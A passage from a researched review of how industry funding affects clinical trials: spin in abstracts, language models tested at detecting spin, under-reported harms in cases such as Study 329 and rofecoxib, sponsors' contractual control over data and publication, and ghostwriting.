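### Whether readers correct for spin and funding

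Spin matters less if readers recognize and discount it, which Boutron and colleagues tested in 2014 with 300 clinicians, mostly experienced researchers. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes them as trial investigators, reviewers and authors of trial reports. The researchers took 30 published abstracts of cancer trials that had missed their primary outcomes and rewrote each one without spin. They disguised the treatment names and randomly gave each clinician one abstract, with or without spin.

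Clinicians who read an abstract with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (interval 0.07 to 1.35) than those who read one without spin, a modest and imprecise effect. They did so even though they rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, which suggests they noticed that something was wrong. Patients and caregivers may be easier to sway. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news stories* (2019), they rated treatments from late-stage randomized trials at 7.2 out of 10 after reading stories with spin and 4.9 after stories without it.

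*A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether doctors correct for who funded a trial. The researchers wrote abstracts for trials of three invented drugs and randomly varied the rigor of the methods and the funding statement. Each abstract listed a drug company as the funder, listed the National Institutes of Health, or listed no funder.

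The 269 internists who responded trusted rigorous trials more and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. But when a company had funded the trial, they rated the same methods as less rigorous and were less willing to believe or act on the findings. In a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2012), Kesselheim said the internists had downgraded strong and weak trials to a similar degree. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, they had the most confidence in trials funded by the NIH.

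This may overstate how much doctors correct for funding in practice. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) notes that the participants knew the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014) showed 354 general practitioners abstracts of real company-funded trials, with or without a funding statement, and found no evidence that the statement had a large effect on confidence in the conclusions. The study could have missed a smaller effect. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019) found that disclosing industry funding made no difference to how Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of an invented drug.

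When doctors trust company-funded trials less, they seem to do so partly for the wrong reason. The internists rated the methods as less rigorous, but on standard measures company trials are about as sound as others and better blinded. The close readings found the problem in the conclusions, which a doctor who distrusts the methods may still accept. Trusting all company trials less can be reasonable if it allows for faults that an abstract cannot reveal, such as unpublished trials, but it gives companies little reward for running better ones. None of these experiments varied both spin and funding, so they don't show whether naming the funder would protect readers against spin.

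### Detecting spin with language models

*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether language models can detect spin. An earlier tool, DeSpin, approached the same task by extracting a trial's outcomes and then looking for several types of spin. The 2026 paper cites manual audits that found spin in 47 to 71 percent of abstracts of trials that did not confirm their hypothesis.

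Yun and colleagues gave 22 models the abstracts from Boutron's 2014 experiment. When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67 percent of the time on average, and the best was right 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the models also rated treatments as 3.38 points more beneficial on average when the abstract had spin, compared with 0.71 points for the clinicians. Asking a model to look for spin before rating the treatment reduced that difference to 1.14 points. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. They do show that a model that can recognize spin when asked may still fail to correct for it when summarizing medical research.

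Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, tested for spin by having a language model determine whether a trial met its primary outcome, first from the abstract's conclusion alone and then from the whole abstract. If the answer changes from yes to no, the conclusion may be misleading. Of 250 cancer trials, 104 had missed their primary outcome, and the best model's answer changed from yes to no for 10 of them. Six of the 10 conclusions did not mention the primary outcome, and two others mixed it with secondary outcomes or reported it for a subgroup. The remaining two were false alarms, in which the model mistook the control treatment for the experimental one.

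Neither study compared spin by funder. *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials* (Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues, 2024) did compare the tone of conclusions by funder, using language models on about 1,500 trials from three leading journals. The tone was positive in 35 percent of industry-funded trials and 25 percent of others. But the primary outcome was also positive more often in industry-funded trials (82 percent versus 54 percent), so the difference in tone may simply reflect better results.

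### How reliable are the coders?

People who code conclusions often disagree. In the study by Yank and colleagues, a second coder checked 24 of the 124 meta-analyses. The coders' agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.74 for results but only 0.60 for conclusions. *Scoping Review of Published Oncology Meta-analyses in High-Impact Oncology Journals* (2023) reports a similar kappa for conclusions, 0.59. Random coding errors usually make a funding effect look smaller, but coders who know the funder and expect a bias may resolve doubtful cases against industry, which would make the effect look larger. Chiu and colleagues found that only 2 of 34 reports on spin had hidden the author, funder or journal from the coders.

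In the blood pressure study, the main coder knew about the financial ties. *How valid were the assessments of concordance between results and conclusions* (2011), a letter from someone whose company writes manuscripts for drug firms, objected to this and rechecked some of the codes. The second paper the letter writer checked had been coded as favoring the study drug, apparently losartan, although it had found losartan and three competitors comparable. That finding looks neutral on Yank's scale, though a finding of equality can still help a company whose competitors claim their drugs are better.

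*Influence of pharmaceutical funding on the conclusions of meta-analyses*, an editorial in the same issue as the study, acknowledged the subjectivity and the lack of blinding but judged the key findings probably robust. The findings are more fragile than that suggests. If only two of the 45 favorable conclusions in the company group were recoded as neutral, the unadjusted difference between the groups would no longer be statistically significant. Bero, the second coder, did not see the financial ties or the authors' names, so blinding was feasible, but she coded only a fifth of the papers.

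## Studies of harms missing from industry-funded papers

There is much less evidence on how sponsorship affects reports of side effects than reports of benefits. Cochrane estimated that industry-sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely as other studies to report favorable results on harms, but this risk ratio came from only four papers and had a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier version of the review, with 48 papers, had concluded that industry studies were less likely to find harms. The newer estimate is too imprecise to confirm or refute that conclusion.

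### Why harms are hard to study

Randomized trials rarely have a harm as their primary outcome, and many side effects are discovered only after patients have taken a drug for longer than a typical trial lasts, as *Clinical drug trials in general practice* notes. Researchers usually enroll enough patients to detect the expected benefit, which may be far too few to detect a rare harm. If a drug raises the risk of a heart attack during the trial from 1 to 2 percent, a trial with 300 patients in each group would have less than a 20 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would need about 2,300 in each group for an 80 percent chance. The sponsor needs a trial large enough to detect the benefit, but if it is too small to detect a harm, the paper can report that the drug was well tolerated.

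Harms are also defined more loosely than benefits. Researchers usually measure a benefit with a score they chose in advance, but a side effect often starts as a doctor's note, such as "sore throat." Someone then assigns it a standard term and a category, such as respiratory disorders. A trial can produce hundreds of adverse events, which are unwanted medical events during treatment, whether or not the drug caused them, so the authors must decide which to report. *Abstracts in high profile journals often fail to report harm* found that 33 percent of the articles it sampled reported no harm in the text. Of those that did, 46.5 percent left it out of the abstract.

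### Fewer harms found, or the same harms called safe

A sponsored paper can make a drug look safer by recording fewer side effects or by playing down the ones it records. *Adverse effects of inhaled corticosteroids in funded and nonfunded studies* (Nieto et al., 2007) examined both possibilities in 504 studies of inhaled steroids. The drug's manufacturer had funded 275 of them, and the other 229 had no drug-company funding.

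The manufacturer-funded studies found a statistically significant increase in side effects 34.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.1 percent for the others (ratio 0.53, interval 0.44 to 0.64). Cochrane's method, which compares the shares of studies with results that favor the product, gives a ratio of about 1.9. But the manufacturer-funded studies more often had design features, such as certain doses, that were associated with finding fewer harms. After adjustment for design, the ratio of 0.53 rose to 0.94 (0.77 to 1.15), so the difference almost disappeared.

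The adjusted figure suggests that manufacturers did not conceal harms that their studies had found. It does not show that sponsorship was harmless, because the sponsor may have chosen a design that was less likely to find harms. For example, testing a low dose could make a steroid look safe to a doctor who prescribes a higher one. But if most patients take the low dose, the manufacturer's studies would be the more useful ones. The adjustment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

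Nieto and colleagues then looked only at studies that had found a statistically significant increase in side effects, about 95 with manufacturer funding and 149 without. Researchers with manufacturer funding were 3.68 times as likely to conclude that the drug was "safe" (interval 2.14 to 6.33). Some of these conclusions may have been fair, since a statistically significant side effect can be minor, and lower doses may have caused milder ones. Still, a ratio this large is hard to attribute to milder side effects alone.

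*Is there evidence for biased reporting of published adverse effects data* (Golder and Loke, 2008) searched for every study that had compared reports of side effects by funder and found six, including the one on inhaled steroids. The evidence on whether the data themselves differed by funder was mixed. In a survey of 370 trials on many topics, industry-sponsored trials reported side effects more completely than others. For two products, manufacturer-funded studies found a smaller risk of harm, but this result came from subgroup analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance.

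The evidence on interpretation was more consistent. In four of the six studies, authors with industry funding were more likely to conclude that a drug was safe, even among trials that had found significant harm. Golder and Loke concluded that industry funding may not seriously threaten the raw data on side effects, but they were concerned about how authors interpret those data.

This agrees with the close readings of conclusions about benefits, in which authors with company ties favored drugs more often than their results justified. It differs from the evidence on efficacy results, which favor sponsors more often and with a fairly narrow interval. This difference may be because companies choose comparators and doses mainly to show a benefit. But with so few studies of harms, it may not be real. All six studies also relied on published reports, so they could not detect side effects that the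 authors left out.

### Comparing published and unpublished versions of a trial

Researchers need a fuller account of the same trial to find side effects that a published paper omitted. Companies write long clinical study reports for regulators, and public registers hold summaries of results. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 studies, most of them about drugs, that compared such sources with published papers.

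In the typical comparison of the same trials, 46 percent of the published papers contained information on adverse events, compared with 95 percent of the unpublished versions. In the eleven studies that compared the number of events, the published papers left out between 43 and 100 percent of them, with a median of 64 percent. The omissions included serious harms. In 18 of 24 comparisons of particular kinds of event, such as deaths or suicides, the unpublished version had more events.

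Golder and colleagues found 20 meta-analyses that reported the risk of harm both with and without unpublished data. Adding the data made 15 of the 20 estimates more precise, but it seldom changed the direction or statistical significance of an estimate. Three increases in risk became significant, and one lost significance.

These findings are compatible if papers omit events from both groups at a similar rate. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients on a drug and 30 of 1,000 on a placebo have a certain side effect, but the paper reports only 20 and 10 of these cases. The risk ratio is 2 either way, but the 95% confidence interval is 1.3 to 3.1 with all the cases and 0.9 to 4.3 with the published ones, so the published increase is not statistically significant. A company can then describe the drug as no worse than a placebo, even though the paper omitted the same proportion of cases from each group.

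Missing data on benefits seem to distort estimates more than missing data on harms do. In Turner's antidepressant study, selective publication and altered analyses inflated the average benefit by about 30 percent. But the contrast is weaker than it looks, because estimates of rare harms have such wide confidence intervals that a real shift is hard to detect. Golder and colleagues warn against inferring from their 20 examples that unpublished data make no difference.

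Their review does not compare funders, so it cannot show that companies omit more harms than academics do. Authors may leave out side effects, or report only the common ones, because journals limit space. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared register entries and journal articles for 202 trials. It found that 99 percent of the entries in the US register listed all serious adverse events for each treatment group, but only 63 percent of the articles did. Hughes and colleagues found that 78 percent of registered industry-funded trials in three leading journals had posted results in the register, compared with 41 percent of the others. A doctor who checks the register may therefore learn more about harms from a company's trial than from an academic one.

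### Study 329, before and after the records were reopened

Study 329 shows in detail how harms in patients' records can be left out of a journal article. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, ran the trial in the 1990s, randomly assigning 275 depressed adolescents to eight weeks of paroxetine (Paxil), the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. In 2001 Martin Keller and colleagues published the results and concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective.

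Critics disputed this for years. *Clinical trials and drug promotion* (Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield, 2008) used internal company documents to argue that the paper had reported its results selectively. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalyzed the trial under an initiative in which outside researchers republish a misreported trial if the sponsor does not correct it. GlaxoSmithKline gave the researchers access to individual patient data and to about 77,000 pages of case report forms, on which doctors had recorded what happened to each patient.

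Le Noury and colleagues found no errors in the company's numbers on benefits. Depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo. The difference was not statistically significant and was well below the 4 points that the trial's protocol, its written plan, treated as clinically meaningful. The only significant benefits in the 2001 paper were on four measures that were not in the protocol. According to the company's report, those measures were in an analysis plan written before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked for evidence of that plan but did not receive it.

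The figures for harms changed much more.

| | 2001 paper | Company's report | 2015 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events, paroxetine (93 patients) | 265 | 338 | 481 |
| Adverse events, placebo (87 patients) | 207 | 277 | 330 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behavior, paroxetine | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behavior, placebo | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Staff missed some adverse events when copying the case report forms into the company's listings. Le Noury and colleagues checked the forms of 93 patients, most of whom had dropped out, and found that the listings omitted 14 percent of the events on paroxetine and 13 percent of those on the placebo. Because these rates were similar, the copying errors did little to make paroxetine look safer compared with the placebo.

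How side effects were coded mattered more. The company used its own dictionary, which classed suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability" and aggression as "hostility." Le Noury and colleagues recoded the doctors' original words with MedDRA, the dictionary that regulators and most companies now use. It has separate terms for suicidal thoughts and for self-harm or attempted suicide. They coded without knowing which drug each patient had taken.

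The 2001 paper also grouped psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system," which gave 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on the placebo. Without the headaches and dizziness, which were common in both groups, the counts are 61 and 15, so the combined category made a roughly fourfold difference look less than twofold. It also explains an odd result in the review by Golder and colleagues. The published paper had more events of some kind than the unpublished version in only three of their 24 comparisons. All three came from Study 329 and concerned digestive and nervous system events.

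The paper then listed only events that affected at least 5 percent of patients, which can leave out rare but serious ones. The company had also assigned events that occurred as patients came off the drug to a later phase of the study. The reanalysis counted these events, so part of the increase from 7 suicidal patients to 11 comes from a longer period of observation rather than from recoding.

The total number of adverse events on paroxetine rose by about 80 percent between the 2001 paper and the reanalysis, but the total on the placebo rose too. Events per patient were 1.2 times as high on paroxetine as on the placebo in the paper, and 1.4 times as high in the reanalysis. The kind of harm reported changed more than the totals did. If paroxetine had no effect on suicidal behavior, a gap at least as large as the paper's 5 patients to 1 would arise by chance about one time in five, and a gap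 at least as large as the reanalysis's 11 to 2 about one time in fifty. Le Noury and colleagues chose not to run significance tests on harms because they knew of no valid way to interpret them.

GlaxoSmithKline denied that the 2001 paper was false or misleading and said it reflected the authors' "honestly-held views." The reanalysis has its own weaknesses. Le Noury and colleagues disclosed that one of them had been an expert witness against the company in cases about paroxetine, and that a law firm had paid another to analyze documents for a class action over the clinical trial. They checked the forms of only a third of the patients, and at least 1,000 pages were missing from those forms. They also acknowledged that other coders might classify some cases differently, including three they had counted as suicidal.

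But some of the evidence of harm does not depend on their judgment. The company's own report recorded serious adverse events in 11 patients on paroxetine and 2 on placebo. Those figures come from the doctors who treated the patients.

A 2004 New York lawsuit over GlaxoSmithKline's reporting of paroxetine trials in children led the company to post its trial results online, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle US charges that included promoting paroxetine unlawfully for adolescents. The journal that published the 2001 paper on one such trial, Study 329, added an expression of concern only in September 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). In April 2026 Retraction Watch reported that a judge had dismissed a lawsuit seeking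 to force a retraction and that the journal had not finished its review. *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) still describes safety reporting in this field as incomplete.

### Rofecoxib and the limits of case records

The published paper on Merck's VIGOR trial suggested that naproxen protected the heart, and it omitted three heart attacks, all in patients taking rofecoxib. These heart attacks happened after the cutoff for counting heart problems. That cutoff was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, which were less common with rofecoxib than with naproxen.

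Merck also tested rofecoxib in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal studied documents from lawsuits against the company. They reported in 2008 that an internal Merck analysis of two of these trials had found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 on a placebo. The published papers on these trials described the drug as well tolerated.

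Unlike a count of papers by funder, records like these can prove that a paper left out harms and show how it happened. They cannot show how often it happens, because they come from cases that already looked suspicious. Researchers reopened Study 329 because they suspected misreporting, and lawyers obtain documents about drugs that may have injured people. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) found examples of selective publication or reporting for about 50 treatments and tests. Isolated misconduct is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the examples don't establish how common the problem is.

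Comparisons of many trials come closer to measuring how much sponsorship contributes. Le Noury and colleagues cite an examination of 142 studies of six psychiatric drugs, which found that journal articles omitted 94 of the 151 deaths and 8 of the 15 suicides in the trial summaries. But these figures don't include a comparison with independent trials. For that, researchers would need to reopen the records of a random sample of both company-funded and independent trials.

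## Contracts and court documents that show who controls data and authorship

The studies described so far mostly infer a sponsor's influence from the results it could have affected. Trial protocols, contracts and internal company documents show more directly how a sponsor can influence a trial, because they record who owns the data, who can stop the trial and who writes the paper. Companies and investigators usually agree on these terms before anyone knows the results, so the terms can't be explained by the sponsor's drug being better. But most of this evidence shows only that sponsors had the right to control a trial, not that they used it to change the findings.

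Unlike court records, protocols also cover ordinary trials, because ethics committees hold the protocol of every trial they approve.

### Sponsors' rights over data and publication

In *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* ("Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials"), Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006) compared protocols with published papers for 44 company-initiated randomized trials, which ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. Gornall (2009) writes in *Industry attack on academics* that the researchers used Danish protocols because they could not get access to British ones.

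In 22 of the 44 trials, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 18 protocols had other constraints, such as requiring that the sponsor be allowed to review the manuscript. In 16 trials the sponsor had access to the data as they accumulated, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time and for any reason. None of the papers mentioned the constraints on publication, and Gornall reports that only one disclosed the sponsor's access to accumulating data. The sample includes only published trials, so it would miss any that a sponsor had kept from being published.

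A Danish drug industry body publicly attacked the researchers and formally accused them of scientific misconduct, although Gornall describes their study as apparently uncontroversial.

The terms have changed little since then. Protocols limited publication in 40 of the 44 trials from 1994–95 and in 41 of 44 from 2004. The sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript in 50 percent of the first group and 61 percent of the second, according to *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), a blog post about the study. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom of information requests to obtain documents on Danish trials approved in 2012 and 2013. Of 32 trials with full industry sponsorship, 29 limited publication. The sponsor owned the data in 19, and ownership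 was unclear in the other 13. The sponsor could stop 23 of the 32 trials for any reason.

Among all 42 trials in the sample, including 10 with only partial industry sponsorship, the sponsor could delay publication in 21, and investigators had to comply with its comments on the manuscript in 13. None of the consent documents told patients about limits on publication. Paludan-Müller and colleagues could not publish detailed examples because they had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents.

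A sponsor's power to stop a trial matters most when the sponsor can also see the results as they come in, because the sponsor can then stop at a favorable moment or abandon a trial that is going badly. A review cited by Paludan-Müller and colleagues found that trials stopped early because the treatment seemed to work exaggerated its effect by 29 percent, compared with trials of the same treatment that continued. Early stopping can therefore mislead doctors no matter who makes the decision.

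The largest of the protocol studies, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), covers 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement that committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved from 2000 to 2003. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86 percent) gave the company the right to block a manuscript or at least to review it.

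A company with review rights can ask for changes, but one with a veto can stop publication. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count these rights separately but combined them because the wording of the protocols was too ambiguous, so the 86 percent does not show how common vetoes were. In a 2004 survey that they cite, about 85 percent of 107 US medical schools said they would refuse terms that let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish. Review rights can be less harmful than vetoes, but they still give the company early warning and a chance to press for changes. An AI developer may have a similar power through a right to redact an outside evaluator's report.

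Some limits on publication protect the research. If each hospital in a large trial published its own patients' results first, small and contradictory samples could mislead readers. A company may also need a short delay to file a patent. Kasenda and colleagues accept both reasons but argue that such limits should expire.

Readers seldom learned about the agreements. In 240 published trials, the protocol gave the company a right to review or block the paper. Of these papers, 177 did not mention the right, 45 disclosed it, and 18 implied that the investigators could publish freely.

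### Authors missing from the paper

Ghostwriting means that the person who wrote a paper is not named as an author. A guest author is named as an author but contributed little. The two often occur together, because a company that hides its writer needs someone else to sign the paper. Ghost authorship is broader and covers any major contributor the paper leaves out, such as a statistician.

Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2007), in *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials*, returned to the 44 Danish trials from 1994–95 to look for missing contributors. They counted a trial as having a ghost author if someone who wrote the protocol, analyzed the data or wrote the manuscript was not named anywhere in the paper, even in the acknowledgments. They found ghost authors in 33 trials (75 percent, confidence interval 60 to 87 percent). When they also counted contributors who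 were acknowledged but not listed as authors, the figure rose to 40 (91 percent).

In 31 trials the missing people were statisticians, so the findings do not show that hidden writers produced three-quarters of the papers. The protocols did not mention medical writers, but four papers thanked them. The company's involvement was visible in at least 28 of the 44 papers, which listed one of its employees as an author.

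The definition is also disputed. Wager (2007), in *Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians*, describes it as only loosely based on the guidelines of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. These require an author to contribute to the design or analysis, help write or revise the paper, and approve the final version. A statistician who only ran the analysis would not qualify as an author. Gøtzsche and colleagues reply that it is wrong to deny whoever did the analysis a chance to comment on the paper and approve it.

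Omitting the statistician from a paper's list of authors hides who did the analysis. In 26 of the protocols, the company was to analyze the data or write the report, and none gave the clinical investigators a part in the analysis. Yet only three papers listed a statistician as an author. But in a survey of authors who had submitted papers to two medical journals, statisticians and similar specialists who contributed significantly were listed as authors 86 percent of the time.

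Some omissions may have been innocent, since about five years typically passed between approval of the protocol and publication, and employees may have changed jobs. But five protocols included the names of the people who wrote them, all company employees, and none of these people were named in the resulting papers. One of them was supposed to be listed as an author, according to the protocol.

### How a company's draft acquires an academic author

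Court documents give more detail about the writing. In 2008 Joseph Ross and colleagues published a study of about 250 documents from lawsuits against Merck over rofecoxib.

Merck employees prepared manuscripts on clinical trials, sometimes with a medical publishing company, and then recruited academics as authors. The academics often appeared first or second in the author list. Bartz notes in *JAMA article on ghostwriting medical studies* that one document had the placeholder "External author?" where the expert's name would go.

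Marketing staff were more involved in review articles. They planned the manuscripts, hired companies to write them, and offered to pay academics to be named as authors, often as the sole author. Ross and colleagues also checked disclosures in 96 published articles on rofecoxib. Of the 24 trial papers, 22 disclosed Merck's funding, but only 36 of the 72 review articles disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or payment to the author. The documents show that ghostwriting occurred at Merck, but not that all 96 articles were ghostwritten.

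These papers were part of a wider business. Bernisson (2026), in *A portrait of commissioned literature*, describes the role of medical education and communication companies, which drug companies hire to plan and write articles. A planned publication typically goes through these steps:

1. The drug company and the communication company agree on the arguments they want to place in the medical literature.
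2. They draw up a publication plan, which can include trial reports, reviews and conference posters.
3. A medical writer drafts the article, and the drug company oversees the work.
4. An academic agrees to be an author and takes public responsibility for the content. The academic may join before or after the first draft.
5. The article goes to a journal. Its acknowledgments may thank the writer for "medical writing" or "editorial assistance."

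*How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes a case involving Wyeth, which sold hormone treatments for menopause. A large government trial had found that the treatment's risks outweighed its benefits. In 2005 DesignWrite, a firm that worked for Wyeth, outlined the argument of an article that had not yet been written. The article would use laboratory and observational studies to argue that the trial was flawed and that hormones might still prevent disease in younger women.

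Sismondo's *Ghost Management* (2007) is named for companies' behind-the-scenes control of several stages of research and publication. Ghost management differs from ghostwriting because a company can plan a paper that an academic writes entirely, and hired writers also help with papers that were not part of any such plan. Surveys of ghostwriting therefore do not measure it. Guest authors may not know that a paper is part of a company's plan, because they see little of how it was produced.

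Estimates of how common ghost management is depend on leaked or published lists. According to Bernisson, Sismondo used a document from a lawsuit against Pfizer to estimate that communication companies had managed between 18 and 40 percent of articles on the antidepressant sertraline (Zoloft). That range covers one heavily marketed drug, so it cannot be applied to medicine as a whole.

Bernisson built a much larger database of 29,911 commissioned papers. Most of them acknowledge medical writing, because that is how she found them. The 4,784 papers she traced through companies' websites and internal documents are more revealing. Of these, 868 acknowledged a communication company and 1,609 listed one among the authors' affiliations, so at least 2,307, or 48 percent, named no such company in either place. Some of the firms also do research, and their websites may list papers for which they supplied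 data or analysis rather than writing, so the 48 percent is not a rate of ghostwriting.

Journal publishers can also have a financial interest in this work. Springer Nature owns the communication company that appeared most often in the acknowledgments, and its journals published at least 119 of the papers that company worked on. In an extreme case, Elsevier published a journal containing articles that were essentially disguised advertisements for rofecoxib, and Elsevier's own communication company was involved.

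### Who designs and analyzes trials now

More recent studies suggest that companies still control much of the analysis, although they disclose this more often. *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) examined 200 industry-funded trials, each with at least one academic author, published in leading medical journals between 2014 and 2017.

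| Stage | Funder involved | Academic authors involved |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 183 (92%) | 167 (84%) |
| Data analysis | 146 (73%) | 79 (40%) |
| Reporting | 173 (87%) | 197 (99%) |

Academics helped report almost all of the 200 trials but helped analyze fewer than half. They did everything without the funder or a contract research organization in only 8 trials, and in 4 of those the lead academic had other financial ties to the funder.

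Rasmussen and colleagues then surveyed the lead academic authors, 80 of whom responded. Most found the collaboration beneficial. Three reported that the funder had delayed publication, and nine reported disagreements, mostly about design or reporting. Twenty-nine said academics had the final say on the design. Ten described a company or contract employee who had worked on the analysis or writing but was not named in the paper.

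These answers may understate the conflict. Sixty percent of the authors did not answer any questions, and 83 percent of the lead academics in the full sample had financial ties to the funder beyond the trial itself. Researchers who had fallen out with a company before publication might also not be listed as authors.

Østengaard, Lundh and colleagues (2020), in *Influence and management of conflicts of interest in randomised clinical trials*, interviewed 20 experienced trial researchers, many of them statisticians or experts in methods. Eight had worked on a trial that they believed someone had tried to influence because of a conflict of interest. In one case, a company looked at early data that it was not supposed to see, found that the drug was not working, and ended its support. The researchers were left with an incomplete database and had trouble getting even that from the company.

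Pressure also came from outside industry. Some surgeons who believed in a new procedure opened the randomization envelopes in advance and gave it to younger patients. Academics asked a statistician for extra analyses that might get their paper into a better journal, and government health officials wanted the power to veto papers they disliked. The interviewees had worked on a median of 37.5 trials each, so reports from eight of the 20 do not mean that 40 percent of trials were affected. The researchers also found most interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample can show how influence works but not how often it occurs.

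Among the 600 most-cited trials published from 2019 to 2022, Siena and colleagues found that industry analysts took part in the analysis of 280 and did all of it for 125. Of the 303 trials funded only by industry, 113 (37 percent) had only industry analysts, and 279 had at least one author who worked for industry. But only 27 of the 600 trials had a first author from industry.

### Does control change the results?

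Companies have contractual rights to block papers, but the evidence that they use those rights is weaker. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask investigators whether companies had used them, but their data allow a rough check. Researchers had published 61 percent of the trials with restrictive agreements and 72 percent of those without, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five. The publication rate was 60 percent for both industry-sponsored trials and investigator-sponsored trials with some industry support.

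This makes widespread vetoes of whole trials less likely, but it does not show whether the published papers were accurate or whether the missing trials had worse results. Investigators can also leave trials unpublished without pressure from a company. In interviews for *Barriers to publishing early phase clinical trials* (2025), cancer doctors described a lack of resources and motivation, as well as problems working with sponsors.

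Company control could be harmful even though there are few reports of open conflict. A company whose own staff analyze the data and write the first draft seldom needs to veto the paper, and academics who hope to work with the company again may avoid conclusions it would dislike. But disagreements may also be rare because the analysis is sound. The contracts and surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations.

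Comparing results by how much control the funder had is a better test. The strongest evidence so far is the review by Nejstgaard and colleagues, which linked a 12 percent exaggeration of benefits to the funder's influence over a trial, not to funding alone. The comparison of the most-cited trials by type of analyst was inconclusive. Control probably changes some results, but its average effect is uncertain and likely much smaller than the frequency of restrictive contracts might suggest.

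### The case for company control and the effect of disclosure

Companies have good reasons to keep control of some of this work. They employ experienced statisticians, and regulators hold them responsible for the data. Gøtzsche and colleagues note that companies were legally required to report the results of the Danish trials to the country's drug agency, so they would have had to analyze the data even if academics also did. Regulators also shape trials. Ten of the academics who answered Rasmussen's survey reported that a drug agency had the main say over the comparator, the outcomes or the final design, but only two of the ten papers mentioned the agency's role.

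Medical writers can help busy researchers publish sooner and more clearly. Under the industry's guidelines, a writer who supports a paper should be acknowledged but need not be an author. Bernisson objects that this reduces the issue to transparency and leaves out who planned the paper and why. Gøtzsche, in *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?*, calls ghostwriting scientific misconduct. Rasmussen and Lundh (2018), in *Shining a light on industry collaboration*, go further and argue that academics should refuse to work on trials where the company demands control, even if it does so openly.

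Disclosure has improved in some respects. Only one of the 44 Danish papers, published between 1997 and 2002, had a conflict-of-interest statement, and 64 percent listed a company employee as an author. That share was 77 percent in the industry-sponsored trials that Kasenda and colleagues studied, 87 percent in Rasmussen's sample and 92 percent in the industry-only trials that Siena and colleagues studied. Companies seem more willing to name their staff as authors than they used to be, although the samples differ and the last two come from prominent trials.

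The statements can still be uninformative. Some of the papers that Rasmussen and colleagues read said that all the authors, as many as 18, had analyzed the data. In 144 of the 200 papers, at least some authors declared access to the data, but only nine papers specified which data, and two of those specified the raw data. Ninety percent of the papers did not mention whether the authors had signed a confidentiality agreement.

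Universities were slow to act against ghostwriting. In 2010 only 13 of the top 50 US academic medical centers prohibited it, and by 2013 no US researcher had been punished for it, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*.

Outsiders can now often check whether a company changed its planned analysis, but they can rarely repeat the analysis because the raw data are seldom available. Siena and colleagues found that full protocols were available for 92 percent of trials funded only by industry, compared with 72 percent of other trials. Statistical plans were available for 86 percent and 62 percent, respectively. Raw data were already available for only one of the 303 industry-only trials and 15 of the other 297.

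## Surveys and models of which questions industry funding pays to ask

A company can influence research without controlling any study, by choosing which questions to pay for. For example, the US tobacco industry supported the work of Wilhelm Hueper, an asbestos researcher at the National Cancer Institute. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes his research as sound and notes that it established a link between asbestos and lung cancer. This helped cigarette companies because it pointed to another cause of the disease.

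Agenda bias arises when the choice of questions makes a body of research misleading, even if every study in it is accurate. For example, a doctor treating arthritis may find many accurate trials of pills and few of exercise, and wrongly conclude that exercise does not help. The methods described so far mostly miss this bias, because counts of favorable results cover only studies that someone ran, and reanalysis cannot recover data that nobody collected.

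### What companies pay to study

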